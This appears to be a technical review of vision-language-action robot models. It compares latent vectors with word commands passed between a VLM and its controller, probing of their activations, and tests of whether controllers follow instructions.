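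When Cui and colleagues skipped the first stage, which trains the projection between the VLM and the policy while the VLM stays frozen, the robot completed no tasks. This happened even when the VLM stayed frozen throughout, so damage to the VLM cannot be the explanation. More likely, meaningless outputs from the untrained projection ruined the pretrained policy. LCB's staged training guards against the same problem. In Cui and colleagues' final model, the first stage takes only 2,000 of 100,000 training steps.

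The largest study is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues), which compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Its VLM sends the action model a single embedding, built from one special token's activations in the last four layers, so the results are particularly relevant to designs like Helix.

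They found that training on robot data alone erodes the VLM's representations, while adding suitable image-and-text data preserves them. The added data also improved performance on unseen tasks and in scenes with changed lighting or textures, and it made the model better at following commands. It made no significant difference on familiar tasks, so a benchmark of familiar tasks can miss the damage. A model trained on several kinds of added data together succeeded in 72.6% of trials on unseen simulated tasks.

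Codes for actions helped much less. Training on latent actions from videos improved results only when robot data was scarce. FAST tokens brought no significant benefit and worsened performance on unseen tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that such exact descriptions of movement push the VLM towards precise control and away from features that generalize.

The apparent contradiction with Driess and colleagues may come from a difference in how the two groups used the tokens. Lin and colleagues add the token and flow-matching losses without a stop-gradient, so the VLM could already learn about movement from the action model. In knowledge insulation, the tokens are the VLM's only source of such training on robot data. The amount of data may matter too. Lin and colleagues got better results from FAST when they included recordings from other robots, and they think FAST might help with much larger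 datasets. A fair test would change only the stop-gradient, by adding it to their model.

### When to let the error through

A frozen VLM is enough only if its embeddings already contain the information the controller needs. Driess and colleagues report a score of 0% for π0 with its VLM frozen, but N1.5 works well with its VLM frozen. N1.5's VLM had prior training in grounding and physical understanding, and the extra layers after it can adapt the embeddings. π0's action model has to use the VLM's keys and values as they are.

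The benefit of training the VLM also depends on the controller's own inputs. *A Dual Process VLA* got good results with a frozen VLM, but its controller has three live cameras and needs the latent mainly to identify the task. A controller that gets visual information only through the VLM has more to gain from training the vision encoder. *OpenVLA* (2024) found that this helped significantly with both VLMs it tested, although in that model the VLM produces the actions itself.

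Training less of the model has its own drawback. In *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025), training only the action model preserved slightly more of the ability to recognize things than training the whole model, but the model did not fit even familiar situations well. LoRA also preserved a little more of this ability, an improvement the paper calls limited.

Training the controller or the projection first can prevent some of the damage, because once it has learned something useful, the gradients it passes back are no longer random. This doesn't address the narrowness of robot data, which calls for continued training on images and text. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead tries to restore the lost abilities afterwards by merging the robot model's weights with those of another model, without further training.

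For a design like Helix, the evidence favours a short first training stage for the controller, then joint training with image-and-text data mixed in. Figure describes neither, and nobody has published a test of this combination on a controller that runs at 200 Hz.

Even the insulated model sometimes ignores instructions. Driess and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the robot data, which insulating the VLM does not correct.

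## Latents compared with commands in words

Unlike a latent, a sentence has a meaning before robot training. If a VLM writes "pick up the apple" and the controller has learned to follow English commands, the two can work together without joint training. Several robot models use commands in words this way, and a few studies have compared them with latents.

### How much each message can hold

A message that picks out one of *N* possibilities holds at most log₂ *N* bits. If the VLM has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token holds at most about 15 bits, and a ten-token command holds at most about 150.

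A latent's capacity is how many numbers it contains times the bits per number. Figure has not published the width of Helix's vector, so the table's entry for Helix is based on an assumed 4,096 numbers, as in DP-VLA, with 16 bits each. The entry for GR00T N1 is based on an assumed input of one camera image, which gives 64 embeddings, and 20 text tokens.

| Message | Calculation | Most it can hold |
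|---|---|---|
| Ten-token command | 10 × log₂ 32,000 | about 150 bits |
| One vector | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 bits |
| GR00T N1's embeddings | 84 × 2,048 × 16 | about 2.75 million bits |

GR00T N1's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists two widths, 2,048 and 1,536, and it is unclear from the file which one applies to the embeddings that reach the action model. With 1,536, the total would be 2.06 million bits. The single vector can hold over 400 times as many bits as the sentence, and GR00T's embeddings can hold more than 10,000 times as many with either width.

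These figures are upper limits, because most strings of ten tokens are nonsense that no VLM would send, and the last digits of a 16-bit number probably make no difference to how the arm moves. The task may also need few bits. Choosing among 1,000 tasks takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Specifying a point on a table one metre square, to the nearest millimetre, takes another 20. So 150 bits would be enough to name an object and give its position. Words are still a poor way to give the position, because "312 millimetres from the left edge" only helps a controller that has learned to use measurements.

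### How much the controller needs

A controller with its own cameras can sometimes tell from the scene what the task must be. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) removed the instruction from a small robot policy and tested it on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share identical scenes, success fell to 8.8%, about what picking a task at random would give. Success did not collapse on the other groups of tasks. The instruction therefore supplied a little over three bits of information on LIBERO-Goal (log₂ 10 is 3.3), and much less where the scene made the task clear.

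Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, turn this into a measure. They add a small generator to π0 that produces a short plan vector, for instance one that specifies which of two cubes to grasp. Another small network converts the plan into eight embeddings for the rest of the model. Their "redundancy principle" is that such a plan should affect behaviour only if it contains information about the decision that the observation does not. They define redundancy as

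*R* = 1 − *H*(*y* | *c*) / ln *m*,

where *y* is the decision, *c* is what the controller already receives, and *m* is the number of equally common options. *H* is the average error, measured as cross-entropy, of a probe that predicts *y* from *c*. If the probe can only guess, *H* equals ln *m* and *R* is 0. If it always knows the answer, *R* is 1. With two options, a probe that was 88% sure each time, and right 88% of the time, would give an *R* of about 0.47.

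Cercola and colleagues got that value in their test on LIBERO, where the robot had to move one of two bowls and the instruction did not specify which. They first trained the plan generator on recordings of π0.5's behavior, in which the scene mostly determined which bowl it moved. They then replaced these recordings with pairs of demonstrations that moved different bowls in the same scene, which lowered *R* to 0.00.

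The steering range, which is the difference in the robot's choices between opposite commands, measures the effect of the plan. It rose from 0.19 to 0.65, although the controller's design, the training recipe and the capacity of the message stayed the same. The difference was in how much of the decision the controller could work out without the message.

Cercola and colleagues found the same effect in another simulated test, where they made the target object invisible to the controller partway through the task. A plan made before the object disappeared raised success by up to 36 percentage points over ordinary π0, and by up to 28 over the same adapted model without its plan. There was no advantage when the object disappeared late or not at all.

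Giving the message more capacity also helps little once it contains what the controller needs. *LaST0* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning part predicts latents for the camera image, the 3D point cloud and the robot's state. Using several tokens for each instead of one did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Systems that send words

Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, built a system with two VLM-based models, both of which started from the same 3-billion-parameter VLM. The upper model receives the camera images and a request such as "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" It writes a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The lower model is π0, which takes that command in place of the user's request:

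*command* = VLM(images, request)

*actions* = π0(images, command, robot state).

The upper model runs again after one second, or immediately if the user says something. It can also add a reply, which the software reads aloud and removes before passing the command to π0.

In Hi Robot, π0 receives its command in words, but inside π0 a second VLM still passes keys and values to the action model, and people can't read these. An observer can therefore read that the robot is about to pick up lettuce, but not which piece π0 has selected or where the fingers will close.

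π0.5 does both jobs with one model. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it first predicts the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates action chunks conditioned on it. It predicts subtasks less often than actions. The actions come from a flow-matching action expert, as *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes, so here too there is a learned representation between the sentence and the arm.

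| Model | What passes in words | What passes as learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | The next step, from the upper VLM to π0 | Keys and values, from π0's VLM to its action model |
| π0.5 | The next step, which the model writes for itself | Internal features, to the action expert |
| Helix | Only the user's command, to System 2 | One vector, from System 2 to System 1 |
| GR00T N1 | Only the user's command, to the VLM | One embedding per token, from the VLM to the action model |
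| VLM2VLA | The subtask, the motion plan and the movements | Nothing, since it has no separate action model |

VLM2VLA, the model in *Actions as Language*, writes the subtask, then a description of how the hand should move, then the movements themselves, all as text. In the paper's experiments, however, the text could specify where the hand should go but not how it should turn.

Systems from 2026 still use a sentence as the command, but more goes into producing it. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the upper policy updates a memory of what the robot has done, then writes the next subtask as the lower policy's command. It can use its first proposal or do more computation before choosing a subtask. *Explicit Language Memory* follows π0.5's two stages and learns from demonstrations to track progress. *WayTrace* (2026) describes a similar system called MEM, whose upper policy keeps a written record of the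 task while the lower policy has a short visual memory.

*WayTrace* concerns robots that navigate cities. Different groups in this field have split the work between models in similar ways but chosen different messages to pass between them. *WayTrace* sends words from an off-the-shelf planner to a model on the robot. VbotNav-0 sends waypoints from a remote policy to an onboard one, and AsyncVLA sends latent action features.

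### The case for latents

Even simple movements lose detail when put into words. Shi and colleagues labelled some small corrections in their recordings with phrases such as "move the right arm to the left", which omit the distance and speed of the movement.

A latent also takes less time to produce than a long text. A VLM writes one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through at least part of the network. Cercola and colleagues found that generating one plan vector was about 80 times faster than generating one written chain of reasoning from the same VLM. But written reasoning can be very long. In *VLA-OS*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write plans of roughly 2,000 tokens, compared with 8 tokens for the actions. A ten-token command would take a tiny fraction of that time, so speed is a much weaker argument against a system like Hi Robot.

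Unlike text, a latent also lets the action error train the VLM. When the VLM sends text, it computes a probability for every token, but the controller receives only the chosen one, and a tiny change in the VLM's weights usually doesn't change that choice. The derivative of the action error with respect to those weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient training cannot use the error to adjust them.

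Word-based systems have to train the planner on labels instead. Shi and colleagues cut their recordings into skills of one to three seconds, labelled each one, and trained the upper VLM to predict the label. If π0 grasped lettuce more reliably when the command was "take a lettuce leaf", this training would not teach the VLM to use that phrase. Training can adapt a latent to such quirks without anyone having to label the steps.

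### The case for words

Words bring meaning from outside the robot data. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) measured how much this helps by changing only the part of a policy that encodes the instruction. The policy succeeded in 11.3% of trials with no instruction, 37.4% with a one-hot code (a list of zeros with a single 1 to mark the task), and 55.6% with the best pretrained text encoder.

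The code tells the policy which task to do, but not which tasks are similar. A text encoder gives similar vectors to "open the drawer" and "open the cabinet", so what the policy learns from one can help with the other. This probably accounts for most of the extra 18 points. Language models with eight to twelve times as many parameters did no better than the best encoder, though each result comes from a single training run.

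This advantage is not unique to text, because the policy received the encoder's embeddings. But unlike the words of a command, a latent can change meaning during joint training.

When a robot's parts communicate in words, people can also correct it in words. A user of Hi Robot can interrupt with "that's not trash", and the upper VLM, which has the object in view, generates a new command. In RT-H, an earlier model, the intermediate messages are phrases such as "move arm forward", and *Physical AI* notes that the model can learn when people correct these phrases.

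The third advantage of commands in words is that the reasoning model and the controller can be replaced separately. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 VLM to write low-level instructions and, separately, the SmolVLA policy to follow them. The policy trained on instructions from the dataset, then received the VLM's instructions during the task. An engineer could replace Gemma 3 with a better VLM without retraining the policy. Replacing System 2 in Helix would require retraining System 1, or at least learning a translation between the two.

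### A plan vector against written commands

The most direct comparison is a simulated test by Cercola and colleagues in which the robot must lift one of two cubes. They trained one controller with three inputs for commands and used only one at a time. For the written commands, they also used ECoT, a model that reasons in text before it acts. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Command | Steering range | Trials with a successful grasp |
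|---|---|---|
| Plan vector | 0.54 | 33% |
| Cube choice from ECoT's written reasoning | 0.02 | 50% |
| Instruction as text in the controller's prompt | 0.18 | 13% |
| Embedding of the sentence, 4,096 numbers | −0.03 | 6% |

The robot grasped cubes more often when the command was ECoT's choice than when it was the plan vector, but the cube it took was almost unrelated to the command. When Cercola and colleagues sent a plan and a conflicting instruction together, the robot followed the plan in all 240 trials.

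The last two rows are harder to interpret. A robot that rarely lifts anything has little chance to show that it can follow a command, so the low ranges in those rows may reflect poor grasping as much as a failure to use language.

Capacity cannot explain the result. The plan has three numbers, or 48 bits at 16 bits each, which is less than a ten-token sentence can hold. The sentence embedding did worst even though it has as many numbers as the vector assumed for Helix.

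Both versions used the same controller and training data, and the version with the sentence embedding had slightly more trainable parameters than the one with the plan. But different models produced the plans and the written commands. A classifier trained on the two options steered the plan generator towards the requested cube, while the model that wrote the commands had no such guidance. Cercola and colleagues also designed the plan's three numbers by hand to represent the decision.

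A later version replaced the hand-designed coordinates with two numbers learned from recorded movements, and steering worked about equally well. So hand-designed coordinates are not essential, although no test compared this version with the written commands.

How well the controller understands language may matter more than the form of the message. On LIBERO, π0 succeeded in only 3 of 300 trials when the instructions no longer named the target, which Cercola and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the exact sentences used in fine-tuning. π0.5, which had broader pretraining, succeeded in 140 of 300. A controller that follows language well might close much of the gap in the cube test. Adding the plan also lowered the rate of successful grasps on LIBERO by 27 percentage points, even when the plan was not redundant.

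### Plans in words, marks and pictures

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of plan on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The plans were words, tokens that mark locations in the image, or a generated picture of the near future. All the models used the same 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and each added part was about 5% of the size of the vision-language model (VLM). A version with no plan succeeded 66.0% of the time.

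| Kind of plan | Used only as a training loss | Generated before acting | Sent by a separate planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 68.0% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Marked locations | 71.0% | 52.5% | 69.0% |
| Goal picture | 72.5% | 67.5% | 71.7% |

In the first column, the robot never writes a plan while it works. Training the VLM to write plans shapes its features, which the action model reads directly, so the message is a latent. In the last column, the planner sends the written plan to a separate policy, as in Hi Robot. The middle column mixes the two, because the action model reads the internal features of the network that writes the plan.

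The latent did better than the written message by 4.5 points. Both systems used the same data and VLM, but the separate policy had a different design and its own image features, so the message was not the only difference. The written plans were also far longer than a command, covering eight items that included the reasons for each step and the positions of objects. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results in the middle column partly to errors that build up over so many tokens.

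Plans in words also did worse than plans given as marked locations or pictures, both of which a person can read. Even with correct plans, the separate policy completed 84% of subtasks with words, 93% with marked locations and 90% with pictures. Some of what words lack in this test is therefore spatial detail, which a robot can get from a box drawn on the image without using an unreadable latent.

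*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reasoning inside a model. Written reasoning improved success only slightly over no reasoning. Training the model to reason in latents improved it much more, and using latents that predict future images improved it further. The paper compares ways of reasoning rather than messages to a controller. LCB's test on sorting tasks did compare messages, but only LCB's own policy had extra training.

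## Probing: what can be read off the activations

A latent's capacity only limits what it can carry. To find out what information it contains, researchers train probes to predict chosen facts from it. If a probe can predict from the latent alone whether a drawer is open, the latent contains that information in some form.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a robot model's latent shows that a drawer is open. She runs the robot through some tasks and saves the latent *z* at every moment. In a simulator, the software knows the state of the drawer, so it can label each moment with 1 for open or 0 for closed. She then fits a weight vector *w* and a number *b* so that

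*p* = σ(*w*ᵀ*z* + *b*),  with σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ),

comes as close as possible to the labels. Here *p* is the estimated probability that the drawer is open. The robot model's own weights stay fixed.

For example, suppose the latent has only two numbers and the fit gives *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. When *z* is (1.0, 0.2), the score is 2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3, so *p* is 0.79 and the probe predicts "open". When *z* is (0.1, 0.6), the score is −0.9, so *p* is 0.29 and the probe predicts "closed".

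The researcher then tests the probe on episodes she did not use for fitting. She has to hold out whole episodes because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If she split an episode's frames at random, the probe could do well just by matching each test frame to a neighbouring frame used for fitting.

The resulting accuracy means little without a comparison. If the drawer is closed in 80% of the test moments, always answering "closed" is right 80% of the time. A control probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than that. A second control is a probe trained on raw features from the image encoder. If the probe on the latent reaches 94% and the one on the image features reaches 91%, most of what the latent probe recovers was available before the language model processed anything.

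For a quantity such as the height of the hand, the probe's output is simply *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*, and the usual score is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the true heights are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres and the predictions are 12, 20 and 28, *R*² is 1 − 8/200, or 0.96.

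Probing works even though the individual numbers in a latent are arbitrary. If another model sends *Rz* instead of *z*, a probe with weights (*R*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* gives the same answers as a probe with weights *w* gave on *z*. But the researcher has to fit a new probe for each model.

### Probes of OpenVLA

Much of the early probing work used OpenVLA. Since it has no separate action model, nothing inside it is a conditioning latent.

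Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, fitted linear probes to all 33 hidden states of OpenVLA's language model, one before the first layer and one after each of the 32 layers. The labels were short logical statements, 224 about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about actions, such as "the robot should move towards the plate". The data came from 50 successful episodes of LIBERO-Spatial, with training and test frames taken from different episodes. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers but clearly lower before the first layer.

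Lu and colleagues report no results for shuffled labels or raw image features, and the labels were easy to predict. They kept statements that were true in 1% to 99% of the training moments, so a probe that always answered "false" would be about 98% accurate on a statement that was true 2% of the time. Only the two bowls start in different places from task to task, and the robot always puts a bowl on the plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the accuracies. It may also have hidden the pattern they expected, with facts about objects in the earlier layers and facts about actions in the later ones.

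Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether the model's activations contain information about what will happen next. They averaged the embeddings of all the image patches at time *t* to get a vector *e*ₜ. The probe had to predict how this vector would change over the next *K* steps,

Δ*e* = *e*ₜ₊ₖ − *e*ₜ,

from the activations at layer 7, 15, 22 or 30. Using the change as the label makes the test harder, because the scene itself hardly differs from one step to the next, and predicting "the same as now" would already score well.

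With 400 LIBERO episodes, the best probes reached an *R*² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps, depending on the task group. They always did better than the best probe on the raw embeddings. All 123 probes with a positive *R*² also passed a test against shuffled labels. The middle layers generally gave the best results.

These controls are better than those in the study by Lu and colleagues, but the comparison with raw embeddings slightly favors the activations. In 12 of the 16 best results, the probe received the embeddings as well as the activations, so it had more information than the baseline. The best result was also selected from several layers and kinds of probe, which raised the chance of a high score.

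Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning some knowledge of how its surroundings change. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe is recovering the robot's planned movement. OpenVLA's activations have to determine its next action, and if the arm is about to move left, the picture will soon show it further left. A stricter test would be whether the activations predict the result of a movement the robot is not about to make. The activations' advantage over raw embeddings was also smaller in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, even though fine-tuning is meant to improve the model on those tasks.

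### Which activations reach the action model

In a dual-system model, a probe on the VLM shows what the action model receives only if the probed activations are passed to it. In GR00T N1.7, these are the embeddings from layer 16. Information that a probe finds at layer 5 may be gone by layer 16. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), the action model in both GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 has access to the observation only through the VLM's embeddings. A probe that recovered everything in these embeddings would show all the information about the scene available to the action model.

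In the π models, the action model receives the keys and values from every layer, not the activations themselves. Driess and colleagues report that each token's activation in their model has 2,048 numbers, while its key and value have 256 each. Converting 2,048 numbers to 512 must lose at least three quarters of the possible directions at that layer. A probe could easily find a fact encoded in one of the lost directions, but the action model could not use that fact unless the keys or values at one of the other 17 layers carried it. Fitting the probe to the keys and values would avoid this problem.

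Many studies also average the embeddings of all tokens before fitting a probe. The action model receives the tokens separately, so it may have access to details that the average hides. For example, if an apple affects only one of 64 embeddings, the average shifts by only 1/64 as much as that embedding does.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the same method to probe the VLMs of π0 and π0.5, which have separate action models, and two single-network models, π0-FAST and OpenVLA. At the best layer for each quantity, the probes recovered the position of the hand with an *R*² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with 0.53 to 0.99. They were much less accurate for the robot's upcoming movements, particularly in DROID's real recordings, where the scores for these movements were about a third lower than on LIBERO.

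This difference between simulated and real data was larger than any difference between the two kinds of model. The comparison is the best evidence so far that findings from single-network VLAs carry over to dual systems, but it covers only the robot's own pose and movements, not facts such as "the bowl is on the plate". The high scores for pose may also be partly trivial, because some of the models receive measurements of the robot's state as input. OpenVLA does not, so the position its probes recovered must have come from the image. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested on a held-out 10% of the data but don't say whether they kept whole episodes together when splitting it.

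### Finding the target in MolmoBot

MolmoBot is a VLA whose action model reads its VLM by cross-attention at every layer. The VLM gets no measurements from the joints, so any information about where the hand is must come from the cameras. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes probes of this VLM in simulated houses. The arm and the target object were teleported to many positions to avoid the regularities of ordinary episodes, and the probes were tested in houses not used to fit them.

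Probes could read the hand's position from layer 20 with an *R*² of 0.92 and the target's position from layer 21 with an *R*² of 0.75. Three directions in the activations, one per spatial dimension, were enough for each position, and the typical error was smaller than the gripper's width. If a robot were reaching for an apple, the embeddings would therefore contain the apple's location about precisely enough for a grasp, as well as the word "apple".

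The VLM encodes the distance from the hand to the target in two ways, one for distances up to 15 centimetres and another for 15 to 70 centimetres. Removing 32 directions that carried the far distances reduced the *R*² for those distances from 0.84 to almost zero, but left it at 0.71 for near ones. The model may separate the two because a robot can tolerate an error of a few centimetres while it approaches an object, but not when it closes its fingers. A single probe for the full range did worse than two separate ones, so using it alone would have underestimated what the VLM encodes.

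The study found similar codes in real DROID recordings with MolmoBot, π0.5 and a third model, MolmoAct2. The hand's position was readable in all three, with an *R*² of 0.78 to 0.92. These recordings don't include the target's true position, so the study measured the distance to the place where the robot eventually grasped something.

### What the VLM knew before robot training

A VLM that has never controlled a robot can already recognise bowls and drawers. OpenVLA's image encoder also includes features from DINOv2, an image model chosen partly because it helps with spatial reasoning. A probe may therefore succeed because of the image encoder or the VLM's pretraining rather than robot training. Probing the original VLM in the same way would test this directly.

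Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, made this check for π0.5. They labelled each moment with the share of the episode still to come,

ζ = 1 − *t*/*T*,

so that five seconds into a 20-second episode the label is 0.75. A linear probe could recover this share from π0.5's activations, and also from PaliGemma, the VLM that π0.5 started from.

In *Progress Probes P²* (2026), Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues measured the difference on successful simulated episodes. The probe reached an *R*² of 0.83 with π0.5 and 0.69 with plain PaliGemma. So most of the readable information about progress was available without robot training, though π0.5 reduced the unexplained variance from 31% to 17%. Robometer, a VLM trained to judge progress from robot videos but not to produce actions, scored 0.63, or 0.76 after further training on the test tasks. Bhardwaj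 and colleagues conclude that learning to predict actions helps more than seeing robots. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in other ways.

Robot training can also make a fact harder to recover. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compares Molmo2-ER, a VLM, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, the robot model made from it, and reports that depth is harder to decode from the robot model's late layers. MolmoAct2's action model uses keys and values from every layer, so it may still get depth from earlier ones. In the last stage of training, on robot data only, the action error reaches the VLM, which knowledge insulation is meant to prevent.

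### The main probes side by side

| Study | Model and layers | Labels | Result | Comparison | Do the activations feed an action model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA, all 33 hidden states | 236 statements about objects and actions | Over 90% accuracy at most layers | None | No, single network |
| Molinari and colleagues | OpenVLA, layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 | Change in the image embedding | *R*² of 0.09–0.18 one step ahead, 0.52–0.67 at 30 steps | Raw embeddings (lower), shuffled labels | No, single network |
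| Buurmeijer and colleagues | π0 and π0.5, best VLM layer; also π0-FAST and OpenVLA | Robot's pose and next movement | *R*² of 0.81–1.00 for hand position | 50% chance level, for the gripper only | Yes in π0 and π0.5, as keys and values |
| *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* | MolmoBot, VLM layers 20 and 21 | Positions of hand and target | *R*² of 0.92 and 0.75 | Unseen houses | Yes, by cross-attention |
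| Bhardwaj and colleagues | π0.5, VLM | Share of the episode remaining | *R*² of 0.83 | PaliGemma, 0.69 | Yes, as keys and values |

None of these studies probes a model that sends a single vector, as Helix does. Bhardwaj and colleagues name GR00T as a model for future work. A single vector would be simpler to probe because there are no tokens to average and the vector is exactly what the controller receives.

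### What a probe's score leaves open

Probes can only test for facts that someone has thought to label. For example, if the VLM's latent vector causes the controller to grip an apple gently because the apple looks ripe, even accurate probes for position and contact will not reveal this.

A probe can also detect something other than the property it was trained to predict. In an ordinary episode, the gripper touches the object at a fairly predictable time, so a contact probe might be detecting task progress instead. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* tested this by teleporting the object into MolmoBot's gripper early, or out of it during a grasp. The contact probe, at layer 24 of the VLM, was 91.3% accurate in ordinary episodes and remained well above chance in these artificial ones.

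A probe for the phase of the task, applied to the action model's activations, did less well in a similar test. The activations separated clearly into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. But freezing the arm during a reach shifted the probe's output towards "grasp" and made commands to close the gripper 43 percentage points more common. In the demonstrations the arm probably stops when the gripper closes, so the activations seem to track whether the arm is moving.

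A low score is ambiguous as well. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* defines a fact as readable only relative to a set *V* of allowed probes and an error ε, if

min E[*d*(*γ*(*z*), *y*)] ≤ ε,

where the minimum is over all probes *γ* in *V*, and *d* measures how far the answer is from the true value *y*. A controller with many layers can extract things that no linear probe can. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) found a similar difference between two action models trained on a frozen VLM. A simple one could not produce effective actions from the VLM's features, while a stronger diffusion model partly could. Molinari and colleagues, on the other hand, found that probes with an extra layer were never significantly better than linear ones, although 400 episodes may have been too few to train them well.

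Even an accurate, well-controlled probe doesn't show that the controller uses what the probe finds. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, could easily decode the instruction from models that mostly followed the scene instead. Bhardwaj and colleagues decoded task progress from π0.5's activations, but could not meaningfully steer the robot using the direction in the activations that their probe had found. The encoded progress may not affect the robot's movements, or the model may use it in a form that a single direction does not capture.

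## Whether the controller acts on what it is sent

A probe can't show whether the controller uses a latent, so researchers also change the latent, or the instruction behind it, and see whether the robot's behavior changes. They have four main ways to do this.

| Change | What the robot's reaction can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Give the VLM another instruction, or none | Whether the words affect the movement | If they don't, whether the VLM or the controller lost them |
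| Blank the latent, for example with zeros | Whether the controller can manage without it | Whether a failure comes from missing content or from an input unlike any in training |
| Delay the latent | Whether the controller needs information that goes out of date | If it doesn't, whether it uses the latent at all |
| Patch in a latent from another task | Whether the latent's content decides what the robot does | If the robot just stops, whether the content or the mismatch stopped it |

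The last test is a form of activation patching. A researcher runs task A and saves the activations *h*ᴬ at some layer, then runs task B, replaces the activations *h*ᴮ at the same layer with *h*ᴬ, and lets the rest of the network run. Patching the VLM's output tests how the action model responds to what the VLM sends it, while patching a layer deep inside the action model tests the processing that happens later.

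### How a controller learns to do without the message

If the apple goes onto the plate in every demonstration at a certain table, a controller with its own cameras can predict the recorded movement from the camera images alone. Its error then shrinks without the latent, and so does the gradient that could have trained it to use the latent.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, call this a vision shortcut and describe it with Bayes' rule:

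P(*a* | *o*, *l*) ∝ P(*a* | *o*) · P(*l* | *a*, *o*),

where *a* is the action, *o* the observation and *l* the instruction. The first factor is the probability of the action given the picture alone. The second measures how well the instruction fits that action. Say the picture gives 0.98 to reaching for the apple and 0.02 to reaching for the tomato, and the instruction fits the tomato 20 times better. The products are in the ratio 0.98 to 0.40, so the robot still reaches for the apple 71% of the time.

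In GR00T and π0.5, the VLM's embeddings include the image as well as the text, so the controller can rely on the image embeddings and neglect the text even without a second set of cameras. It then depends heavily on what the VLM sends, but not on the part that names the task. GR00T N1 chose between two fruits at chance level, which is consistent with this pattern.

### Taking the instruction away

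Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from three VLAs on LIBERO. One was OpenVLA-OFT (OFT below), a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions.

| Model | With instructions, average | Without: Spatial | Without: Object | Without: Goal | Without: Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

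Only on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, did every model need the words. OFT lost almost nothing on LIBERO-Object.

Grant and colleagues found the same order in a much larger study, with over 420,000 episodes on five VLAs (π0.5, OFT, GR00T N1.5, and the smaller SmolVLA and X-VLA). With an empty instruction, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 70% of trials on LIBERO-Object and in none on LIBERO-Goal. The exact figures depend on the setup. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, they report 31.6%, while Fang and colleagues report 56.6%.

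A large drop in success when the instruction is replaced with an empty string doesn't prove that a model uses the meaning of its instructions, because an empty string is also an unfamiliar input. On LIBERO-Object, SmolVLA fell from 89.2% to 0% with an empty string, while OFT's score barely changed. SmolVLA also scored 0% with a single meaningless token, so it seems to need an instruction in a familiar form to do anything.

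π0.5 sometimes treats the instruction in a similar way. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. In another test they swapped the name of the object, and the hand's final position did not change significantly.

### Giving a new instruction in a familiar scene

A more demanding test keeps a scene from training but gives the robot a different instruction. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 such tasks, LIBERO-CF. They counted how often the gripper touched the object named in the new instruction and how often it reached for the object from the original task.

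| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the original task's object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 and π0.5 did about equally well at touching the named object, although π0 had lost far more when the instruction disappeared. So the removal test had overstated how well π0 follows words.

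Some of these failures may come from lack of practice, since the models had no demonstrations of the new tasks in these scenes. To separate the two causes, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from the table in one group of tasks and kept the new instructions. Averaged over the three models, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore do many of the tasks they had failed, but had gone to the familiar object instead. The remaining failures may come from lack of skill.

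The instruction does have some influence. Fang and colleagues measured it as the difference between the action with the instruction and the action from a policy without one, and then amplified it:

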